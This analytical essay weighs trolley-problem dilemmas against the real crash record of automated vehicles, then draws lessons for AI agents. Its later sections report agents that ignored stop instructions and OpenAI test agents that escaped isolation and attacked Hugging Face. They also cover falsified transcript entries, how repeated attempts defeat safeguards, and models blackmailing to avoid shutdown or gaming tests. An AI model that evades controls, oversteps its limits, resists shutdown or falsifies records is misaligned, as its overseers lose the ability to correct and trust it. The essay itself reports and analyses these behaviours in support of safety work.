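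The car's speed before she appeared therefore mattered a lot. The NTSB has not published the impact speed or how far away she was when she came into view, so the table below is only illustrative. It assumes that a child appears 6.5 metres ahead and stays in the car's path, that the brakes take half a second to act, and that the car then slows by 8 metres per second every second.

| Speed before braking | Distance needed to stop | Result |
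|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 6.2 m | Stops just short of the child |
| 17 mph | 7.4 m | Impact at 8 to 9 mph |
| 25 mph | 13.4 m | Impact at 23 to 24 mph |

The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet to the south. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that NHTSA is examining three questions, none of which is about whom to hit: whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, how its software treats speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact.

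Stopping can cause harm too. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) collects incidents in which automated vehicles stopped in bad places, including one that reportedly blocked police on their way to a mass shooting. In another incident, vehicles that stopped because of bad weather obstructed traffic, and in a third, vehicles stopped close together in traffic lanes and could not clear the road. These incidents are good reasons to plan where a car should stop and how people can move it afterwards, but much weaker reasons for a car to swerve when someone runs out in front of it.

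Braking is least satisfying when the danger is coming towards the car. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, imagine a heavy truck that veers into the path of a car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly man. Even here, regulators can settle what the car should do without ranking the victims. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, cites a United Nations regulation on Level 3 lane-keeping systems, which allows a car to swerve only under three conditions:

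- The manoeuvre is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking.
- It does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

Under these conditions the car would brake and stay off the pavement. That is still an ethical choice, since all five passengers might die. Hölzer defends braking as the default because swerving exposes new people to danger and its results are harder to predict, especially if the car leaves the road. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, which would benefit from a rule that is easy to program, but the point about uncertainty holds for any carmaker.

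The first complaint is therefore largely right. None of the serious harms in the record came from a dilemma, and earlier or harder braking would have helped in most of these crashes. Fifteen cases are too few to rule out dilemmas, however, and a large enough fleet may eventually encounter one.

### Is a dilemma the wrong model?

An imaginary case can teach us something even if it never happens, so the critics also need to show that dilemmas misrepresent the decisions that matter. Nyholm and Smids argued that they do in July 2016, weeks after the Moral Machine went online. They identified three differences between the trolley problem and programming a car.

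Deciding how an automated car will behave differs from deciding what to do in the trolley problem, where one person chooses on the spot and is allowed to consider only a few facts. Engineers, companies, lawyers and the public decide how the car will behave long before any emergency, and they can consider whatever seems relevant.

Trolley cases also leave out questions of responsibility, such as why the brakes failed or who let a bystander reach the switch. Nyholm and Smids argue that people planning for real crashes have to settle who must prevent harm and who must answer for it afterwards. This mattered in the Tempe crash, where Uber relied on a safety driver to handle emergencies and prosecutors then charged only her.

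Finally, trolley cases treat uncertain outcomes as certain. In the truck example, the truck's weight and the slipperiness of the road are unknown, as is whether the truck's driver will steer back or the man on the pavement will jump clear. Many people would refuse to kill him to save five passengers, but might accept a 1% chance of killing him. Designers can't use a trolley case to decide where between 1% and 100% the risk becomes unacceptable.

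Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, reached a similar conclusion by considering how the software might work. Roff expected automated vehicles to use a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model for acting on incomplete information. The system assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world, chooses the action with the best expected reward over time, then updates the probabilities after each observation. It makes a long series of small decisions based on rewards that engineers have defined in advance. To train such a system on crash dilemmas, engineers would have to show it hundreds or thousands of examples and specify the right answer to each, and philosophers have not agreed on those answers.

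This is a good objection to treating a dilemma as a single moment of choice. It is less convincing as an argument that designers cannot program ethical rules, because much of the software in the investigated crashes contained explicit ones. For example, Uber's engineers wrote a rule to wait one second before emergency braking, and Cruise's wrote rules for when to pull over after a collision.

Himmelreich's alternative is to study ordinary driving. *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day* argues that the hard questions come from mundane situations such as crosswalks, and that society has to agree on the answers because they affect everyone. Cruise's robotaxi faced such a situation when it sped up towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, correctly predicting that she would be out of its lane in time. How much a car should slow down for someone who will probably be out of the way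 is a question about time, comfort and risk, and it comes up on nearly every trip.

### What trolley cases can still do

Defenders of dilemmas reply that critics misunderstand what the dilemmas are for. In a 2017 article that Roff discusses, Lin said that they test whether the number of lives at stake matters and whether killing is worse than letting die. He did not expect engineers to copy the answers into software. In Fortune's *Autonomous Car Ethics* (2016), he said that ethics is vital to these engineering problems but need not be a "literal translation of philosophical problems".

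Keeling gives the fullest defence of the dilemmas, comparing them to the ideal gas law in physics. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, yet the law predicts the behaviour of many real gases quite well. Similarly, a simplified case may reveal which features of an action matter morally, and those features may matter in messier cases too.

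Keeling also answers the objection about risk. A standard way to choose under uncertainty is to pick the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ *p*(*w*) × *u*(*a*, *w*),

where *w* is a way the world might be, *p*(*w*) is the probability that it is that way, and *u*(*a*, *w*) is the moral value of the result. A trolley case reveals nothing about *p*, but Keeling argues that it can help people work out *u*, without which the formula is useless.

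Suppose a motorcyclist is sliding towards a crowd. A car could accelerate into him, killing him but deflecting the motorcycle, or it could brake and let him hit the crowd. Keeling thinks braking is morally permissible, and concludes that reducing harm cannot be all that matters. His objection is to an early version of *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, in which De Freitas and colleagues called avoiding harm the main safety goal for any driver. This is a little unfair, because a main safety goal need not be the only thing that matters morally. But the example shows that "minimise harm" is not a complete instruction.

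A risk-based approach to driving keeps the moral question without assuming that anyone is certain to die. In an invented example, a car carrying one person overtakes a cyclist.

| Position when passing | Cyclist deaths per 10 million passes | Occupant deaths per 10 million passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the cyclist | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Closer to oncoming traffic | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A car that minimises total deaths passes closer to the cyclist, while one that protects whoever is in most danger gives the cyclist more room, because this lowers the highest individual risk from 4 to 3. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed a rule of the second kind, in which the car picks the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance of survival. Better sensors could make the risk estimates more accurate, but people would still have to choose between the rules.

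An automated car behind a cyclist may not have to choose between two people's safety. It could wait until the road is clear, which may be safer for both. Noah Goodall, who argued in 2016 for replacing trolley problems with risk management, objected that they offer two options when a real car has more. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) goes further and proposes a protected cycle lane that no car can enter. Trolley cases exclude both solutions by design, which makes them useful for comparing principles but poor for finding safer options.

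Keeling concedes that some uses of dilemmas fail. Software that takes a trolley case as its input needs data on how many people are in danger and how likely each is to survive, which a real car often lacks. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) likewise argues that researchers are mistaken to use dilemmas as benchmarks for whether an algorithm acts ethically. A car's software could give approved answers to every scenario on the Moral Machine website and still lose track of which way a pedestrian was walking.

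Another weakness of surveys is that the answers depend on the options offered. Hölzer discusses a study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray that let people say they wanted the car to treat both sides equally. When people had to choose a side, 79.7% preferred to save those of higher social status, but only 12.7% did when equal treatment was an option.

Even the preference for saving more lives may be weaker than surveys suggest. A 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair reported that 81.6% of people in this study still wanted to save the larger group when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the supplementary data and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment and 17.9% choosing to save more people. If Hölzer is right, one of the clearest results of dilemma surveys depends heavily on forcing people to choose one group over the other.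 A government that used such surveys to write rules for cars could enforce preferences that most people don't have.

### Value choices made long before a crash

Designers can decide who bears a risk without writing a rule about victims. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan call this the statistical trolley problem in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. For example, a bull bar, a rigid frame on the front of a vehicle, can protect the vehicle in a collision but makes the front more dangerous to pedestrians. Nobody who fits one chooses a victim, but if enough people fit them, more pedestrians will die. Small choices in driving software can shift risk between groups in the same way over millions of trips.

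The crash record contains several such choices. The table gives one interpretation of who stood to gain and lose from three of them, though none of the companies described its decision this way.

| Design choice | Who stood to gain | Who bore more risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software waited a second before emergency braking | People in the car and in traffic behind, from fewer false stops | Anyone in front of the car |
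| Ford's cruise control, at highway speed, ignored vehicles it had never detected moving | The same groups | People in stopped vehicles, and the Ford's own occupants |
| Cruise's robotaxi pulled over after a collision it judged mild | Other traffic and emergency services | Anyone under or beside the car |

Uber's choice is the clearest example because the company cited false alarms as its reason. It made that choice well before Elaine Herzberg stepped into the road, without judging her age, her status or even whether she was a person.

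The dilemma literature might have prompted someone at Uber to ask who would be put at greater risk for a smoother ride. But to answer well, the company would have needed to know how often its software raised false alarms, how often it recognised real hazards late, and how often safety drivers looked away. The trade-off may not have been necessary, since Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms at low speeds. Anyone who debated the ethics as if the two risks were fixed would have missed the chance to reduce both.

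A system can also distribute risk unequally without anyone intending it. Hölzer points out that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller, and that software may recognise some groups poorly if they are rare in its training data. An average detection rate can hide these differences, so engineers have to measure performance separately for each group. How reliably the system detects children matters much more to a child about to cross the road than whether people online would choose to spare her over an adult.

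Some of the strongest critics accept that designers make choices like these. Anthony and De Freitas (2019), in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, expect companies to teach cars to prioritise detecting pedestrians over parked cars, and acknowledge that this is an ethical choice. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says cars are unlikely ever to have to solve trolley problems, but that the distribution of risk may be the real issue, which is close to Bonnefon and colleagues' position. The two sides disagree mostly about whether the trolley problem helps introduce the subject.

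The second complaint goes too far as a criticism of trolley cases in general, because designers need moral principles to decide how to distribute risk. It is much stronger against dilemmas like the Moral Machine's, in which the car knows exactly who will die and the only question is whom to spare.

### Did safety work lose attention or money?

Reasonable evidence suggests that dilemmas took up a large share of public discussion. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar then at Stanford, wrote in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015) that journalists, regulators and academics had asked the "who to kill" question more than any other in late 2014. An influential working group he belonged to briefly listed the trolley problem as one of the most significant barriers to fully automated vehicles. Smith thought a more basic question was how safe these vehicles should be before companies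 sell them. Hill (2021), a philosopher who considers the Moral Machine project seriously misguided, wrote that the project dominated public discussion of the issue.

In Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, Himmelreich says that philosophers often followed an agenda set by public discussion. If so, public interest in trolley dilemmas partly prompted the academic papers, and journalists might have kept asking about the dilemmas even without them.

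There is little evidence that safety work suffered. Roff writes that the focus on trolleys "seems to blind experts and practitioners" to other ethical problems, but gives no budgets, staff numbers or examples of safety projects that lost out. The published version of *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* argues that dilemmas should not inform engineering or policy, but this recommendation is not evidence that they had already displaced anything.

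Smith's working group is the best example of dilemmas reaching a policy agenda, but Smith doesn't say that the group dropped anything to make room for them. Only a few of the German Ethics Commission's 20 rules address dilemmas. In the United States, NHTSA declined to verify limits on where Autopilot could run or to require safety assessments from developers. It gave legal and practical reasons, none of which involved crash dilemmas. The dilemma debate could still have distracted officials, who might not mention that in a formal reply, but the reasons they gave are enough to explain the decisions.

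Surveys about dilemmas were cheap. Bonnefon and colleagues paid 1,928 people 25 cents each for the six surveys behind their 2016 paper, a total of $482 before fees and salaries. Some public money also went to research that moved away from dilemmas. The US National Science Foundation supported a project on moral judgement in realistic traffic, described in North Carolina State University's *Ditching the Trolley Problem* (2023). One grant is weak evidence of the overall pattern, and there seems to be no published comparison of spending on dilemmas with spending on driver monitoring, hazard analysis or crash investigation.

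The dilemma debate did draw in developers. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, describes a reported statement by a Mercedes-Benz manager that seemed to support putting a car's own passengers first. But a statement to the press takes almost no effort. Nothing in the NTSB's investigation of Uber suggests that the debate contributed to the company's weak safety management. Uber's wish to run more test cars is a much better explanation than the debate for its decision to remove the second person from each car.

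Diversion is most plausible in academic work. Hölzer cites a 2023 review of research on ethical theories in automated driving, which found that the first such publication appeared in 2014 and that most still did not address technical implementation. The philosophers and psychologists who wrote about dilemmas probably would not have fixed Uber's tracking software, but they could have written more about complacency, blame and consent to public testing, which need their skills and came up repeatedly in the investigations. Some did, including Nyholm and Smids, who published a discussion of responsibility before the Tempe crash. A count of papers cannot show how many others would have done so without the trolley problem.

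The debate could also have affected safety by changing what people believe about automated vehicles. Anthony and De Freitas suggest that publicity for dilemmas may make the public distrust these vehicles, which would lead to more deaths if they are safer than human drivers. (Anthony was the chief technology officer of a company making software for such vehicles, so he had a stake in public trust.) Hölzer worries instead that idealised scenarios make the technology look more capable than it is. A person who hears that cars will soon weigh one life against another may assume that cars can already recognise a stationary fire truck. Both effects are possible, but none of these writers measures them. In the Autopilot crashes, the system's name and usual reliability more directly explain why drivers trusted it too much.

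Academic interest has since moved towards ordinary driving. In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021), Smith, De Freitas and their co-authors call for vehicles to show something like common sense on real roads. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas* lists their criteria: driving should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. These criteria cover more of the crash record than a choice between victims does. For instance, a robotaxi that drives off after hitting someone fails at least the first three. But "reasonable" still needs a definition before anyone can test for it.

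More recent papers take up that problem. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* proposes training cars to behave as a driver with practical wisdom would, and *Goodness behind a wheel* studies moral judgement in realistic traffic simulations. The crashes are also used in teaching. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a class in which students discussed who was responsible for Herzberg's death and whether a backup driver who gets 0.2 seconds' notice provides meaningful safety. The students were also told that the software could recognise pedestrians only at crossings, which simplifies the NTSB's account, but the failure they discussed was real.

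## What the record suggests for general-purpose AI agents

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who has advised NHTSA on safety, has already tried to carry lessons from cars to other kinds of AI. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 essay for IEEE Spectrum, she drew five:

- Automation replaces human errors in operation with human errors in coding.
- It is hard to predict how AI will fail.
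- Estimating what is probable is not the same as exercising judgement under uncertainty.
- Maintaining an AI system matters as much as creating it.
- AI affects the larger system around it, as when stalled robotaxis block a street.

Later cases fit her list well. Waymo's school bus fault, for example, was introduced by a routine software update. But her lessons are mostly about the software, and there is as much to learn from the crash files about supervisors, limits on use, companies and investigators. Researchers have begun to collect evidence on each of these from AI agents themselves.

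### Approving an agent's actions

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, which puts the user in a position much like a safety driver's. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

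The same article reports a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. The decline looks like automation complacency, although tiredness would produce the same pattern. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

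Anthropic ran the experiment to support a change to its product. In "auto mode", a classifier (a separate piece of software) reviews each action instead of the user, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic does not report what share of safe commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, which a full comparison would need. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

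Anthropic's figures also show that adding the human check to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused six of these, or 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught. As in the supervised cars, the human backup was least effective where the main safeguard had failed.

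People are better at catching failures when something alerts them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes it had a defect that those checks missed. Participants readily identified the defects that made the checks fail. They often missed the others while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, or misread the evidence when they had it. Similarly, the safety driver in Tempe responded promptly to an alert earlier in the trip but missed the later failure, which came without one.

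Some evidence points the other way. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of Claude Code usage, found that new users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users also let more actions through automatically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts the share of sessions with full automatic approval at about 20% for new users and higher for experienced users. The analysis interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be a better use of attention, but an interruption shows only that the user noticed something, not that they would notice a critical command.

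Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be easier to disagree with, but the difference still suggests that designers should ask people fewer questions, and only about decisions large enough to merit thought.

### Limits that an agent cannot ignore

A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Yan (2026) uses this incident in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* to show that instructing an agent to respect a limit does not enforce it. The NTSB drew the same distinction between the warnings in Tesla's manual and the conditions that Tesla's software checked.

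Developers can enforce limits on agents too, usually by running them in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that they should not be able to reach outside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

Deciding where the limits should be is harder. Ford could list the roads where BlueCruise would work hands-free, and those roads change little from day to day. An agent may discover new tools during a task, and a tool's name may not reveal what it can do. Yan tested whether a language model could sort tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. On 100 tools that weren't used to refine its instructions, the model's answers matched the human reviewers' 90% of the time for the main action and 69% of the time for the complete set of actions.

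Even a correct label describes only what a tool can do, not what it is about to do. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but the same command aimed at a public website may leak the company's secrets. An operational design domain (ODD) for cars can ignore the purpose of a trip, because a limited-access highway has no cross traffic no matter who is driving or why, but an ODD for agents often has to consider the purpose of an action.

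Users might set the limits themselves, since they know what they want done. Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and another relied on an AI reviewer. A third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

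The standing rules gave the weakest protection. People who wrote them blocked a share of excessive actions 20 percentage points lower than people who decided case by case (the 95% range is 8 to 32 points), and 14.5 points lower than the AI reviewer. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, people approved 133. Those approvals are not all reliable evidence of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and recommends that tools separate what an agent is technically allowed to do from what its user intended.

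Developers also need a way to detect when an agent has broken a limit. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

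The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* points out that OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Ford was similarly slow to learn of its BlueCruise crashes, but customers were using those cars, while OpenAI was running its agents in its own test.

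### Responsibility in teams of agents

Developers increasingly run agents in teams, which raises the question of who is responsible for the safety of the whole team, a question usually asked about companies. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model.

In their main task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No solution could do both, so the results show which goal the agents failed to meet. Each team had a manager that divided the program among eight coders. The researchers ran the task about 30 times for each arrangement on each of five Claude models.

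Teams of agents usually did worse on safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, a team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. With two of the less capable models, the gaps were about one point and five points. But capability does not explain the pattern, because Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, on a second task about recommending news without spreading misinformation. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from a single agent's behavior or from the team's results on another task.

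The table shows how much each arrangement improved on an ordinary team in the sepsis task, taking the five models together.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat for the team | 13 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26 | 76% |
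| Safety lead and specification | 32 | 62% |

The right-hand column comes from a check on the cause. Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did each of these less often. They tended to keep to their own part of the program and to ignore or explain away problems elsewhere. After the researchers accounted for these behaviours, most of the gap between teams and single agents disappeared. They call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each coder more cautious.

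Having agents review one another's work was not a reliable remedy, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. Neither was telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, whichever part of the program it came from. The safety lead could also change any part of the program, but it was the only coder responsible for the safety of the whole system.

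This closely resembles what went wrong at Cruise, where more than 100 people attended a meeting about the dragging and nobody made sure that regulators knew. Similarly, Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager. But the experiment is better evidence about how to organise agents than about how to organise companies, because agents have no careers, bosses to please or quarterly targets. It also tested only Claude models, and its evidence for diffusion of responsibility was much weaker on the news task. Since the two goals conflicted, a "safer" result was also more expensive, and some hospitals might reasonably have chosen a different balance.

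### Who investigates an AI incident

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is the closest thing so far to an NTSB investigation of AI agents. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, with far less power than crash investigators have.

| | NTSB | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to investigate | The NTSB chooses which crashes to examine | Needed OpenAI's agreement |
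| Scope | The NTSB decides | Seven agreed questions, over dates that OpenAI chose |
| Evidence | Can subpoena records and witnesses | What OpenAI agreed to share |
| Publication | The Board adopts its own findings | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Preventing a repeat | Makes recommendations | OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were out of scope |

OpenAI was fairly generous within these terms. It invited the investigators back twice when they found gaps in the data, gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and let them question nine of its researchers. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

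The arrangement still affected the result. METR acknowledges that its judgement calls during drafting and redaction were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. The NTSB also depends on company engineers to explain their products, but it can subpoena a company that stops cooperating, whereas METR could only have withdrawn.

The most important omission from METR's report was how the behaviour arose in training, which was out of scope. A month before the report, METR had proposed requirements for a thorough investigation. According to The Decoder, these included running every model involved, interviewing staff, searching the training data, and ideally retraining a model without some of that data to see what changed. At OpenAI, METR could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack.

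Without such work it is hard to know what an incident means. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model is misaligned, because closer study has often found a benign explanation. The main evidence about the role of training here comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company found training runs in which models were rewarded for getting around broken or missing tools in unintended ways. If this contributed to the attack, better isolation alone would not remove the whole cause. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. Cruise's two reports also came from firms that the company had chosen, and federal prosecutors later took a harsher view than either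 report.

Some people want an investigative body with real powers. In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. After METR's inquiry, a commenter on LessWrong's copy of the summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", required by law if companies would not grant it for serious incidents.

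Governments can already compel evidence in other ways. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026, according to Axios. But an attorney general looks for broken laws, which gives a company good reason to say as little as possible. The NTSB is meant to avoid that problem by investigating without assigning blame, and that approach would be worth copying. An AI safety board would also need a regulator willing to use its findings. The NTSB's recommendations on the limits of Tesla's Autopilot went unheeded for years while NHTSA declined to act.

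### Reporting duties in California and the European Union

Investigators can't examine incidents they never hear about. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most computationally demanding models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

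The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack may not qualify, because it caused no known injuries and METR found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. NHTSA's crash-reporting order has a similar gap, as the school bus cases showed.

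The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The AI Office can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, powers that METR lacked. It is more like NHTSA than the NTSB because it enforces rules as well as investigating incidents. Neither law creates a separate body to find out why an incident occurred.

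Near misses may matter more than the harms these laws define. In May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, METR published a review that documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder notes that four companies gave METR non-public information for the review. Their participation was voluntary, so a company with more to hide could have declined.

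### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

OpenAI's agents looked for ways around their limits, which none of the cars in the crash record did. Uber's software did not register that the safety driver was looking down, and would have behaved the same way if she had been watching. METR found that OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and went ahead, mainly to learn how the test was scoring them. The agents did not need to be hostile to humans to defeat the safeguards, and this behaviour does not show that they were.

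Unlike an automated car, an AI agent may repeatedly try to get around its safeguards, which makes it more likely that one attempt will get past all of them. In the earlier invented example of a stopped car, two independent safeguards failed together once in 20,000 encounters. Suppose that an agent's safeguards are equally good, and that 1,200 agents each try 20 different ways around them. The chance that at least one of those 24,000 attempts succeeds is about 70%. If the agents share what they learn, as OpenAI's did, later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

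Agents can also tamper with the evidence. Crash investigators sometimes find that a recorder saved nothing, as in San Antonio, but no car has edited its own data to make its driving look better. METR found deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the examples it found were small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents ran on a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR noticed no lies from these agents but was not confident that it would have detected them.

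People can learn from car crashes because crashes are frequent and each one hurts only those nearby. Carmakers and robotaxi companies report thousands a year, most of them minor, so engineers can find many faults before they kill anyone. The process is still slow. The Delray Beach crash closely repeated the Williston crash nearly three years later. If a system could cause a catastrophe, a second failure might be far worse than the first, or the first might leave nobody able to investigate.

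The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability per trial is roughly 3/*n*. Fifty releases of powerful models without a catastrophe would therefore be compatible with a risk of up to about 6% per release. Showing that the risk is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 uneventful releases, and this assumes that each new model is as safe as the ones before it. For the worst outcomes, developers and regulators have to rely on near misses, deliberate tests and argument much more than their counterparts in road safety do.

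The models also change faster than investigators can study them. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, the gap between teams and single agents ranged from 1 to 59 points across five models from one company, so even a careful finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

Other differences favour agents. An agent about to delete a database can wait hours for a person to answer, whereas a car travelling at 70 mph can't wait for its driver to think. Developers can also make many of an agent's actions reversible, which is not possible with a collision. Investigators can run the same agent through the same situation hundreds of times, as long as the developer keeps the model and lets them use it. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its main model after the attack and barred its own researchers from using it. That may have been a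 sensible precaution, but it prevented these repeated runs, which are one of the best ways to investigate AI.

### Ethical dilemmas as training material

The crash record gives little support to the idea that cars needed answers to dilemmas, but a language model may learn something from dilemmas that a braking system can't. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's older models had behaved badly, including one where a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

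| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 0% to 1% |

The last result is surprising because the training and the tests had so little in common. In the training examples, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or escaping oversight, and asked the AI for advice. In the tests, the AI itself could reach a goal in these ways. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers had a model revise each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

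This partly answers Roff's objection that engineers would need thousands of examples with agreed answers. Anthropic produced the examples with AI and used its own constitution as the standard, without waiting for philosophers to agree. The result does not support the Moral Machine's approach, though. Anthropic's dilemmas were about honesty, rules and oversight, not about whom to kill. Examples that only demonstrated the right choice also helped much less than examples that explained it, and the Moral Machine's survey of preferred victims supplies choices without reasons.

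There is good reason to doubt how far such training carries over. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits, which makes a problem harder to detect while leaving most of it in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The advice training did better on an older version of the audit, but that audit also uses artificial situations. A model might also behave well because it recognises a contrived story as a test. The experiments used older models that could not have read about the blackmail scenario in their original training, but a model could still guess that it was being tested.

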